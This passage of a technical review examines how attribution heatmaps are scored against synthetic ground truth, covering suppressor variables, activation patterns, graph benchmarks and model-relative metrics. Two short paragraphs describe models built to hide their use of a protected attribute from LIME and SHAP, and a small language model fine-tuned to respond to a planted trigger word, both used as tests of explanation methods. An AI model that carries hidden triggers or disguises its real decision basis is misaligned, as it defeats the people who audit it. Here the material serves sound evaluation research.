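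However, a method that scores lower than the filter may still have correctly identified the pixels the model uses. The pattern happens to suit the filter. The filter also cannot mark pixels that a model uses to cancel noise, whereas an attribution method may mark them correctly and score lower as a result.

### What correlated backgrounds do to the scores

On correlated backgrounds, the heatmaps of the linear model and the perceptron often showed halos of importance on pixels just outside the shapes. These pixels are probably suppressor variables, which help a model subtract the noise inside the shape. They lie outside the mask, so any importance assigned to them lowers the score.

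Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (*The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, 2026) returned to this problem with 8-by-8 versions of the images. Averaged over sixteen attribution methods, precision was lower with correlated noise than with independent noise. They then applied whitening, which transforms the pixels so that they no longer correlate, and trained new classifiers on the whitened images. Three of the five transforms they tried brought the scores nearly back to their level with independent noise. The other two, which remove the correlations pixel by pixel, helped less. This is good evidence that the correlations caused much of the drop. However, the improvement was not consistent across methods, and a whitened image differs somewhat from the one a doctor would look at.

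### How far the scores can be trusted

Because the team tuned the pattern strength α separately for each dataset, it differs greatly across XAI-TRIS:

| Problem | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Moving shapes | 0.575 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| XOR | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they could not keep every dataset close to their target of 80% accuracy, and that scores are hard to compare between problems because each problem needs its own trained model. Scores are also hard to compare between backgrounds, because in three of the four problems the pattern is weaker on correlated noise than on independent noise. A lower score on correlated noise could therefore partly reflect a fainter shape. Only XOR uses the same strength for both. The high scores of LRP and integrated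 gradients on moving shapes also look less impressive because those shapes are among the most conspicuous in the benchmark.

The mask records what the program planted, but Clark and colleagues point out that a model may rely on only part of it and be just as correct. They chose scores that penalize false marks more than omissions, but concede that precision and the earth mover's score still fall when a heatmap omits part of the mask. For this reason they call a perfect score "perhaps impossible".

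The effect can be large. In the linear problem, a model could learn only whether the T is present, since an image without a T must contain an L. A perfect heatmap of that model would mark the T and leave the L blank. Its mass accuracy would be 1, but to match the mask, half of the importance would have to be moved from the T's position to the L's. If the shapes are half a diagonal apart, the earth mover's score would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, well below the 0.875 for random numbers. It is therefore safer to read mass accuracy alongside the earth mover's score than to trust a ranking based on only one of them.

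*Explainable AI needs formalization* describes the correct explanation in such data as "partially or fully determined" by the statistics of the data. In the linear problem, the statistics determine which pixels differ between the groups, but not which of them a given model will use.

### When researchers test their own method

Clark and colleagues did not invent most of the methods they tested. Many newer results come from researchers testing their own method, often on a benchmark they also designed or adjusted.

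Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduced PatternLocal, which corrects the output of methods like LIME to remove importance from suppressor variables. They tested it on three of the XAI-TRIS problems, with independent and correlated noise. It generally did much better than the other attribution methods on XOR and the moving shapes, but the Sobel and Laplace filters matched or beat it on moving shapes with correlated noise, which they attribute to the shapes' sharp lines. The filters failed on their example brain scans with artificial lesions, which have no clear edges. Over the whole set of scans, though, PatternLocal and LIME both scored worse than the other attribution methods, and 97% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions. They suspect this is because PatternLocal gives every patch some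 importance, while the other methods leave much of the image almost blank.

Haufe is also one of the designers of XAI-TRIS, but the tuning is a bigger concern. Gjølbye and colleagues ran 200 trials for each dataset and pattern strength to find the settings that gave each method the best earth mover's distance from the true masks. They used separate images for tuning and testing, and tuned LIME and integrated gradients the same way. But PatternLocal has four settings to tune, while plain gradients and guided backpropagation have none. Researchers with real scans have no masks to tune on, so they may not find the settings PatternLocal needs to match these results.

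#### Shapes in crowded scenes

A 2026 test of class activation maps (CAMs), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, uses the *Where's Waldo?* dataset from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. The dataset has six classes because each of the three shapes can be filled or empty. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on scenes not used in training.

The paper uses the masks to test scores that need no mask, since only those scores are available for real photographs. It computes the cosine similarity between each mask and the heatmaps of ten attribution methods, then checks which of the mask-free scores agree best with that similarity. The widely used Average Drop, which measures how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the highlighted parts, agreed least. Average Drop is flawed because a heatmap that marks the whole image equally causes no loss of confidence and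 so gets the best possible score.

The paper's own score, ARCC, agreed best. It is high when a heatmap is compact, when the heatmap changes little if the network is given only the highlighted parts, and when disturbing the highlighted pixels lowers the network's confidence more than disturbing the others. On a second simulated dataset, of artificial birds, one of ARCC's components did about as well as the full score.

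The paper then uses ARCC to test its own attribution method, RefineCAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from several layers of a network to sharpen them. This test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which have no ground truth. RefineCAM raised the score in 13 of 20 combinations of network and CAM method. It had the highest score on three of the four networks, for example 0.65 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the same CAM method without refinement scored 0.47. On the fourth, VGG11, the existing method DeepLift scored highest at 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the best refined CAM. Scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.3.

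These results are encouraging for RefineCAM but somewhat overstate its advantage. The unrefined CAMs came from the earliest stage of each network, where the paper describes them as noisy, while most people take them from the last stage. The simulated shapes support using ARCC as a score, but they do not directly show that refined heatmaps match a mask better, which could have been tested on the same dataset.

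#### Tables of numbers

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, tested attribution methods on simulated tables, each with 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of the first five features, and the label is the class whose score plus noise is highest. Because Katakam chose the weights, a formula gives the true importance of each feature in each row. It multiplies the size of the feature's weight by the distance of its value from the average, then divides by the total for all five features. The sparse task uses curved functions and products of the first five features, and the interaction task uses mostly products of the first six. For these two tasks, Katakam calculated the true importance numerically, by changing each feature slightly and measuring the effect on the true score.

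The new method, AGOP-IxG, filters the gradient to keep the directions in which the network's output varied most during training, then multiplies each feature's value by its filtered gradient. Katakam reports the share of importance each method gave to the pure noise features. The table below shows the share given to all other features, called the mass accuracy, averaged over four repetitions. The last row shows the result of scoring all features equally.

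| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| SHAP | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Input × gradient | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Equal scores | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

AGOP-IxG comes first in every column, by a wide margin on the sparse task. Precision scores were closer, with LIME slightly ahead on the linear task (0.915 against 0.895) and SHAP and AGOP-IxG almost equal on the sparse task (0.515 and 0.514). LIME's results are easier to explain here than in XAI-TRIS. Its simple linear model fits well when there are only 20 features and a linear rule, but when features matter in combination, LIME does barely better than giving every feature the same score.

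There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Katakam's true importance is a feature's value times a gradient, the same kind of quantity that AGOP-IxG estimates. This similarity can't fully explain the ranking, because plain input × gradient did poorly, but a true importance based on Shapley values might have favoured SHAP. The true importance also refers to the score of one class, while the labels depend only on which class scores highest. Adding the same amount to all three scores would leave every label unchanged, so a network could learn the task perfectly and still have different importances from those in the formula.

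Precision has an additional problem in the two non-linear tasks. In the sparse task, the score of the first class depends on only two features, but the precision calculation appears to use the true top five. Three of those five would then be features with no importance, selected by the order in which the program lists them. This may partly explain why no method got much above 0.5.

Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, about income and credit card defaults, by removing the features that each method ranked highest and retraining the network. The five methods performed almost equally, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. Katakam attributes this to the test averaging importance over all rows, while AGOP-IxG is designed to explain individual rows.

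#### A shared platform

One remedy is to have someone else run the test, as on the prototype website described in *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). Researchers upload the code of an attribution method, and the platform runs it on fixed, already trained models. It publishes the method's precision, mass accuracy and earth mover's score on a leaderboard with those of existing methods. Users can download the training data and the models, but the test images and their masks stay on the server. This prevents users from tuning a method on the answers the way Gjølbye and colleagues did with their validation images.

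At the time of the paper, the team had tried the platform only on XAI-TRIS. They planned to add brain scans with artificial lesions and a simpler dataset in which they control the suppressor variables exactly, with Germany's national metrology institute as host. A leaderboard makes methods easier to compare, but every score on it still depends on the designers' decision about what belongs in the mask. EXACT's mask excludes suppressor variables, so a method that marks them loses points even when the model uses them.

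## Should a heatmap highlight a feature that helps the model but does not differ between the groups?

In a photograph, a white wall in dim light can look the same as a grey wall in bright light. If the photograph includes a sheet of white paper, a model can estimate the lighting from the paper and correct for it. The paper looks the same on average next to either wall, so it is a suppressor variable, like the pixels near the shapes in the blurred-noise images of XAI-TRIS. Clark and colleagues mention that background showing the lighting could be a suppressor in images. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the medical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can interpret a reading better if it also has the patient's age.

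Whether benchmarks should penalise a heatmap for marking a suppressor is disputed, since the model does depend on it.

### An example with two features

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a dataset with only two features:

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here z is the class signal, +1 in one group and −1 in the other. The noises η₁ and η₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The second feature contains only noise, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right half the time.

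However, if the noises are correlated, x₂ reveals part of the noise in x₁. The best estimate of η₁ from x₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)x₂, and the best linear classifier subtracts it:

f(x) = x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)x₂

The weights are therefore proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂). With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio s₁/s₂ is about 1.26 and the second weight is about −1.01. The feature without class information gets about as much weight as the informative one, but with the opposite sign.

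This weight is correct, because the subtraction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.29, which raises accuracy from about 87% with x₁ alone to about 97% with both features. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem either, because the suppressor can rank above the informative feature. With variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, its weight is about twice as large.

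### Why many methods mark the suppressor

The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so a gradient heatmap marks x₂ as strongly as x₁ in this example. LIME recovers roughly the same weights. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, and the usual version of SHAP uses the feature's average in place of the baseline. With either method, x₂ scores zero only if its value equals that reference.

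Permutation importance doesn't use the model's weights, but it also assigns importance to the suppressor. Shuffling x₂ breaks its link with η₁, so the classifier adds unrelated noise instead of subtracting the shared noise. In the example, this lowers accuracy from 97% to about 81%. The formula derived by Wilming and colleagues, which uses squared error instead of accuracy, gives x₂ about a quarter of the importance of x₁.

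Counterfactual explanations also fail. They look for the smallest change to an input that would reverse the classification, and in the example that change alters both features by almost the same amount. A doctor could conclude that changing x₂ would help the patient, when it would change only the model's output.

### Activation patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) had already described this problem in brain recordings. In its simplest example, one channel picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who took large weights as a sign of brain activity would wrongly conclude that both channels contain the brain signal.

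Their solution is to separate two questions. The weights, which they call a filter, show how to combine the channels to extract the signal. The activation pattern shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a linear model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each feature and that output:

a = Σₓw = Cov(x, f(x))

Here w contains the weights and Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. For the suppressor in the two-feature example, this gives

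Cov(x₂, f) = c·s₁·s₂ − (c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

while the informative feature gets 1 + s₁²(1 − c²) ≈ 1.29. The suppressor scores zero because the classifier has already subtracted all the noise that x₂ shares with x₁, so the output no longer varies with x₂.

Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each. The activation patterns correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights correlated at only 0.44, or at 0.65 and 0.76 with two kinds of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The team also analysed an EEG recording (electrical activity measured at the scalp) of a person resting in a parked car, using filters that isolate the alpha rhythm. A single source in the brain could explain each of the five patterns with a correlation above 0.96, but the correlations for the filters were only 0.27 to 0.56. The true sources in this recording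 are unknown, but the patterns are more plausible because the signal from a source inside the head spreads smoothly across the scalp.

Brain researchers still use the method. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to connections between brain regions, and *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts age, and notes that the pattern measures covariance with the predicted age, not the actual age. The pattern therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

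However, an activation pattern can also mark features that the model ignores. Suppose a third feature contains the class signal z plus its own noise, and the model gives it a weight of zero. Its covariance with the output is still 1, because both contain z, so the pattern marks it. The pattern is therefore suitable for finding where the signal appears, but not for finding which features the model needs.

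### A benchmark with 64 pixels

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) compares attribution methods on 8-by-8-pixel images. The class signal is a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor, which varies from image to image but is unrelated to the class, appears in the upper left and upper right corners. A classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left one. Every pixel also contains correlated noise.

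The team generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength. The ground-truth mask contains only the two signal blobs. The team scored the heatmaps by precision and by AUC-ROC, where 0.5 is chance.

The table combines these results with the formulas from the two-feature study. A dash means that the study did not include the method.

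| Method | Score of the suppressor with two features | Performance with 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | Zero | Near perfect |
| FIRM | Zero | Near perfect |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Zero | Near perfect |
| M-plots | Zero | – |
| Gradients | Not zero | Intermediate |
| SHAP | Not zero | Intermediate |
| LRP | Not zero | Intermediate |
| LIME | Not zero | Poor (about 0.6) |
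| Permutation importance | Not zero | Poor (about 0.6) |
| Anchors | – | Poor |
| Integrated gradients | Not zero | – |
| Counterfactual explanations | Not zero | – |

FIRM and M-plots use the model's average output among inputs that share a given value of the feature. Anchors looks for a small set of features sufficient to keep the classification the same. The result for Shapley values depends on how researchers compute them. One version divides up the share of variance that a model explains. It gives the suppressor zero when researchers use a single model, but not when they train a new model for each combination of features.

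Permutation importance and LRP even gave the upper right corner, which contains no signal, much more importance than the lower left corner, which contains only signal and noise. Removing the lower left blob, so that the distractor contaminated every signal pixel, made the problem worse.

The methods that passed have an advantage, because the benchmark defines importance as a statistical association with the class. In linear data, covariance is enough to detect that association, and activation patterns measure covariance. Their success shows that they can detect the association, but it doesn't show that the benchmark's definition of importance is right. Wilming and colleagues also found that the PatternNet and PatternAttribution heatmaps of a single image barely resembled the image and looked much like the average over all images. Such heatmaps may reveal little about why the model classified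 one patient as ill.

### How often suppressors get high scores

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, argue that the examples by Haufe and colleagues are special cases in which the signal is weak compared with the noise. They used semi-simulated data, made by adding an artificial difference to real recordings from 38 usable electrodes inside the skull of one resting epilepsy patient. They divided the recordings into two invented conditions and added a signal to one of them, on between 2 and 38 electrodes and at strengths from 1 to 8 times the noise.

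Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the electrodes by weight. Electrodes without an added signal ranked high mainly when the signal was weak, and they rarely reached the top ten. Testing each electrode separately for a difference between the conditions, which researchers often treat as the safe alternative, also gave false positives, but when the signal was strong. They conclude that weights are sometimes trustworthy, but that it is hard to know when.

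This is evidence that the problem is not always severe, but it comes from one patient, and the study did not vary the correlation between electrodes, which largely determines a suppressor's weight. The ratio −c·s₁/s₂ does not depend on the strength of the signal, so the best classifier for the two-feature data needs the suppressor just as much when the signal is strong. The study probably got its result because a trained classifier gains little from cancelling noise once the groups are easy to separate, and regularisation then keeps the unnecessary weights small.

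Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. They recommend that researchers run simulations that resemble their own data.

### The case for leaving suppressors out

The argument against marking suppressors goes as follows:

1. People who see that a feature is important assume that it is associated with the outcome.
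2. A suppressor has no such association.
3. A heatmap that marks a suppressor therefore misleads people.

Wilming and colleagues conclude that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls this the statistical association property and argues that attribution methods need it if people are to use them to check models, make discoveries or choose treatments. Association is necessary but not sufficient for importance, since a model may ignore an associated feature.

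In the benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues show how highlighting such a feature can mislead clinicians. In their example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model diagnoses the disease better if it adjusts for sex. A clinician who sees that sex is important to the model may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it doesn't, may reject a good model.

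The claim about what people assume is plausible, but Wilming and colleagues present it as their belief and don't test it on users. The best support for it is that researchers in the studies described in the first section routinely treated highlighted brain regions as signs of disease.

In the simulations, suppressors have no association with the outcome because the program generates them that way. In real data, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, a suppressor will often have some association of its own, and it is then unclear how much importance it should get. This makes the condition difficult to apply. With enough patients, even a tiny association is statistically significant, so a feature that helps almost entirely by cancelling noise could still qualify as important.

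### The case for including them

One argument for highlighting the suppressor is that the model depends on it, so a heatmap that leaves it out misrepresents the model. In the two-feature example, replacing x₂ with unrelated values reduces accuracy to 81%, below the 87% of a classifier trained without x₂. The same would happen in a new hospital where the noise in the two features was no longer correlated. An engineer who relied on the activation pattern would have no warning of this.

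Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which features influence a model can be useful, for example in debugging. But they object that methods that change one feature at a time create inputs that don't occur in the data, because correlated features change together. *Explainable AI needs formalization* goes further and questions what it means for a model to use a feature. It gives the example x₁ = y − x₂, where the outcome y is independent of x₂. The best model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. Although x₂ is in the model's formula, the output is statistically independent of it.

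In the blood pressure example, a patient's normal blood pressure changes as they get older, and a model that adjusts correctly for age gives the same risk as before. But if someone types the wrong age into the patient's record, the blood pressure stays the same and the predicted risk changes. People who maintain medical software have to worry about typing errors, so they still have a reason to want age on the heatmap, despite the objection.

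### Which purpose favours which side

Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon with a brain-computer interface, a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. The surgeon needs to know where a brain function is located and could cut the wrong tissue if the map included suppressors. The interface must extract the signal as accurately as possible, and it would become less accurate if someone disconnected a channel because that channel only measures the heartbeat.

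The search for biomarkers resembles the surgeon's problem. A suppressor is not a sign of the disease, so highlighting it would mislead researchers. But a diagnostic test based on the biomarker may also need to measure the suppressor to be as accurate as the model.

In an audit, whether to highlight such a feature depends on what the auditor needs to know. *Explainable AI needs formalization* considers a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict how well people will work, or to remove the effect of sex from other information about them. An auditor who needs to know whether the model takes sex into account at all should use a method that marks suppressors. If the question is whether the average score differs between men and women, the auditor can compute the covariance between sex and the output, which is zero if the model has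 removed the effect completely.

Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that are both associated with the outcome and marked by a conventional attribution method. This would remove suppressors and features that the model ignores. For an audit, showing the two maps separately would be more informative. In a linear model, a feature with a large weight but no activation is probably a suppressor, and combining the maps would hide it.

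### Recent responses and the problem of interactions

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), from researchers outside this group, takes up the argument with the example of a loan decision for which LIME highlights the applicant's age. The model may use age only to adjust other variables that do predict default. *Feature salience* (2026), from the same group as the benchmarks, extends the criticism to tests that remove features and measure the effect on the model. It considers these tests unsuitable for finding out whether a model relies on a shortcut, because they reward methods for marking suppressors.

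The most substantial revision comes from within the research group itself. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) concede that considering each feature's association with the outcome separately is not enough. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random, and each sample's group depends on their product, as it does with the two shapes in the XOR images of XAI-TRIS. The association condition would rule out both features, although no classifier can predict the group without them. The XAI-TRIS mask nevertheless includes both shapes. (The example in *cc-Shapley* uses 0 and 1, so each feature is associated with the outcome on its own.)

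Martin and Haufe therefore propose to judge each feature in the context of the others, using knowledge of what causes what. Their main example is a diabetes test on patients who have eaten breakfast against their doctor's instructions:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest. A glucose reading of 130 is normal after 110 grams of carbohydrates, since the expected reading without diabetes is about 129. After 20 grams, the same reading suggests diabetes, because the expected reading without it is only 93. So among patients with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are less likely to have diabetes. As a result, ordinary Shapley values calculated from the data give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against the disease.

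The new method, cc-Shapley, calculates what would happen if someone set the context variables to given values instead of observing them. Setting the glucose value would break its link with breakfast, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The method credits the glucose reading with the improvement that comes from knowing what the patient ate.

In another simulated example, ordinary Shapley values give a high body mass index a negative score, although it raises the risk of diabetes. Body mass index would meet the association condition because it is associated with the disease, but its negative score would still mislead a doctor. The new method gives a high body mass index a positive score.

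This approach requires researchers to know the causal structure, and different causal structures can produce the same data. In the example with the product, a program could draw both features at random and calculate the group from them. cc-Shapley would then give importance to both features. The program could also draw the group and the first feature, then choose the second feature to fit. The data would look identical, and a classifier would still need both features, but cc-Shapley would treat the first feature as a suppressor and give it zero importance.

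The number of models to train also grows rapidly with the number of features, because the method considers every combination of the other features. Martin and Haufe add that a causal diagram assumes each variable always means the same thing, which a pixel usually does not. They did not apply the method to images.

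## What if the model did not learn the planted difference?

The ground-truth mask describes the data, while the heatmap is supposed to describe the model. Even if everyone agrees on the mask, a correct heatmap will not match it when the model ignores part of the planted difference or uses something else. This is the main objection to checking heatmaps on simulated data.

### Data ground truth and model ground truth

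The term "ground truth" can mean two things here, as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* points out:

- The data ground truth is the set of features that carry information about the group, by construction of the data. It is the same for every model.
- The model ground truth is the set of features that change the output of the particular model under examination. Two networks with the same training data can have different model ground truths.

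If the model ignores a planted feature, that feature belongs only to the data ground truth. A suppressor variable can belong to the model ground truth without differing between the groups.

Suppose an image has three pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 are both bright (1) in one group and both dark (0) in the other, so they are redundant features. The programmer meant pixel 3 to be noise, but a mistake in the code makes it match the group as well. The mask marks only pixels 1 and 2 as the planted difference. A model can classify every image correctly using any one of the three pixels, so its accuracy doesn't show which pixel it uses.

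| Pixel the network uses | Pixels the heatmap marks | Correct? | Mass accuracy | Precision | Cross-correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | No | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the network uses pixel 1, a correct heatmap scores no better than one that marks only pixel 2, which the network ignores. A heatmap that marks both gets a perfect score, although half of its importance is in the wrong place. If the network uses pixel 3, the correct heatmap has a mass accuracy of zero, and a heatmap that does not show the programmer's mistake gets a perfect score.

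In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that used only part of the planted difference. They had placed informative objects in the centre and at the edge of each image. The network classified the training images with 100% accuracy, but their test showed that it used only the objects at the edge. They call this an example of the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for when many models are equally accurate but use different information.

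The effect on scores can be large. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of small tests for attribution methods, placed shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In one dataset, every combination of object and background was equally common. In another, some objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, so the background also helped to identify them. With a convolutional network, integrated gradients put 95% of its importance on the object in the balanced dataset and 53% in the unbalanced one. The method was the same, so the drop probably reflects the network's use of the background. A benchmark with only the unbalanced images would still have made the method look poor.

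Lee and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of an image to any other. Even on the balanced images, integrated gradients placed only 68% of the importance on the object. They suspect the transformer is less likely to combine neighbouring pixels. That may be right, but the mask can't show whether the transformer used the background or integrated gradients marked it by mistake.

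### Planted shapes in graphs

Much of the criticism comes from work on graph neural networks, which classify sets of nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a typical simulated dataset, a program attaches a small pattern of nodes, called a motif, to a random graph. The motif determines the label, and a correct explanation is supposed to mark it.

Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, recommend simulated data but find that existing datasets don't allow a fair comparison of methods. Two later papers, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) and Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, summarise the pitfalls:

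- A network may choose one group by default and switch only when it finds the other group's motif. The default group's motif then has no effect on the output, so a correct explanation leaves it out.
- Part of a motif may be enough to identify the group. It is then wrong to expect the explanation to contain all of it.
- A network with low accuracy may have learned something unrelated to the motif.
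- A trivial rule, such as marking the nearest nodes, may match the motif without using the network at all. The edge filters in XAI-TRIS did well for the same reason.

The default answer is easy to overlook because both groups have a motif and the network is accurate on both. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this with a graph network made of decision trees, whose rules people can read. When the network distinguished houses (a five-node motif) from cycles, its explanations were correct for houses but not for cycles. The paper attributes such errors to bias terms, constants that a network adds whatever the input is. If a constant decides the answer, no node should be marked as important.

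Even the data ground truth can be uncertain when nobody planted it. MUTAG, for example, is a collection of real molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. Many studies treat a nitrogen dioxide group (NO₂) as the correct explanation, and Agarwal and colleagues list the group, when attached to a carbon ring, as one valid explanation. But according to *DT+GNN*, every molecule in the collection contains this group, in which case its presence can't separate the two classes.

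Agarwal and colleagues deal with redundancy by listing every acceptable explanation and scoring the heatmap against the closest one. They use the Jaccard index, the number of features that the heatmap and the explanation share divided by the number that appear in either. In the three-pixel example, the acceptable explanations would be pixel 1, pixel 2, or both. A correct heatmap that marks only pixel 1 would now score 1 instead of 0.5. A heatmap that wrongly marks only pixel 2 would also score 1, so the change lets more wrong heatmaps pass.

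Wrong explanations have scored well in practice. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, 2023) describes a dataset in which the type of random graph can be linked to the type of motif, so that a network can be deliberately trained to be biased. PGExplainer, a popular attribution method for graphs, gave similar explanations for the biased and unbiased networks, and both agreed closely with the motifs. The method would have scored highly against the mask in both cases. The exact explanation of the biased network is unknown, but a good method should have exposed the bias.

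### A score that ignores the model

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) generalize the objection into a principle they call model relativism. A score should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. Scoring against a fixed mask for each image violates this principle because the mask is the same for every model. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) add that someone can exploit this by choosing a model with identical predictions that misleads both the attribution method and the score.

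They also criticise studies that use a linear model's weights as the ground truth. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, several common scores depend only on whether the heatmap has the right signs and ranks the first feature higher. The same heatmap would score equally well if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98. This part of the argument is weaker because a score that compares the sizes of the numbers, such as the mean squared error, would distinguish these models.

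Rawal and colleagues propose a replacement called AXE. For each input, AXE takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds other inputs with similar values of those features, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for the original input. The explanation scores well if these predictions are accurate. Unlike most re-classification, AXE predicts the model's output rather than the true label.

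AXE, a metric for scoring explanations, was tested on ten models that decided by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but were built to trick LIME or SHAP into marking a harmless attribute instead. AXE gave higher scores to explanations that named the protected attribute in all ten cases. Two other metrics, which alter features and measure the change in the model's output, scored those explanations higher in only 10 of 20 comparisons.

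However, AXE doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the three-pixel example, the network uses only pixel 1, but pixel 2 predicts its output perfectly, so an explanation that wrongly marks pixel 2 gets a perfect score. In the experiment, the harmless attributes predicted the output much less well than the protected attribute did (AXE scores of 0.68 to 0.77, against at least 0.95), so the test didn't include a harmless attribute that closely copied the protected one.

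Baer cites this criticism and replies that a model with high accuracy probably relies on the planted feature when nothing else separates the groups. This argument is reasonable when the feature is a single number, but less convincing when it is a shape of 256 pixels.

### Confirming that the model uses the feature

One remedy is to check what the model relies on before scoring any heatmap. Bastings and colleagues (2022) proposed a protocol for text in which researchers insert an artificial shortcut into the data and verify that the model uses it.

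For example, a researcher could add a made-up word to the positive film reviews in a training set. After training, the researcher adds the word to new, negative reviews. If the network now classifies them as positive, it relies on the word, and a correct heatmap should rank the word highly. If the predictions stay the same, a heatmap that leaves out the word may be correct, so the researcher shouldn't count it as a failure.

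Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They further trained two versions of it to give one fixed response when the prompt contains a trigger word. One version responds to the trigger more reliably but does worse on other tasks. The table shows how much of the importance fell on the trigger word, where 1 is the best score.

| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
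|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

All five methods look nearly useless on the ordinary version, and most do far better on the reliable one. The methods rank in the same order on both, but their scores depend heavily on how consistently the model follows the planted rule. Feature ablation removes one word at a time and measures the change in the output. This is almost the same as testing whether the model uses the trigger, so its perfect score isn't surprising.

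Checking that the model relies on the shortcut takes extra work, and the researcher may fail to make the model use it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph networks, warns that it is "not always straightforward" to insert correlations that change a model's decision. The check also covers only what the researcher tests, so if the shortcut is a phrase, the researcher has to test each word separately, because the network may react to just one of them. A word that decides the label by itself is also much easier to find than the weak, scattered evidence in most real data.

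### Removing parts and recording the change

Researchers can also take the ground truth from the model itself. They remove one part of the input at a time and record how much the output changes:

g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

Here f is the model's score for the class, and g replaces the mask. A part that the model does not use gets zero, even if the program planted it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built the FunnyBirds dataset for this purpose. It contains cartoon birds with exchangeable parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, and each of its 50 classes is a particular combination of parts. To remove a wing, the program draws the same bird without it and fills in the background. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a wing is a familiar kind of input for the network.

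In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended the approach and tested nine attribution methods on three kinds of data.

- For binary images, they reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. Some classes had differed only in colour, which left 47.
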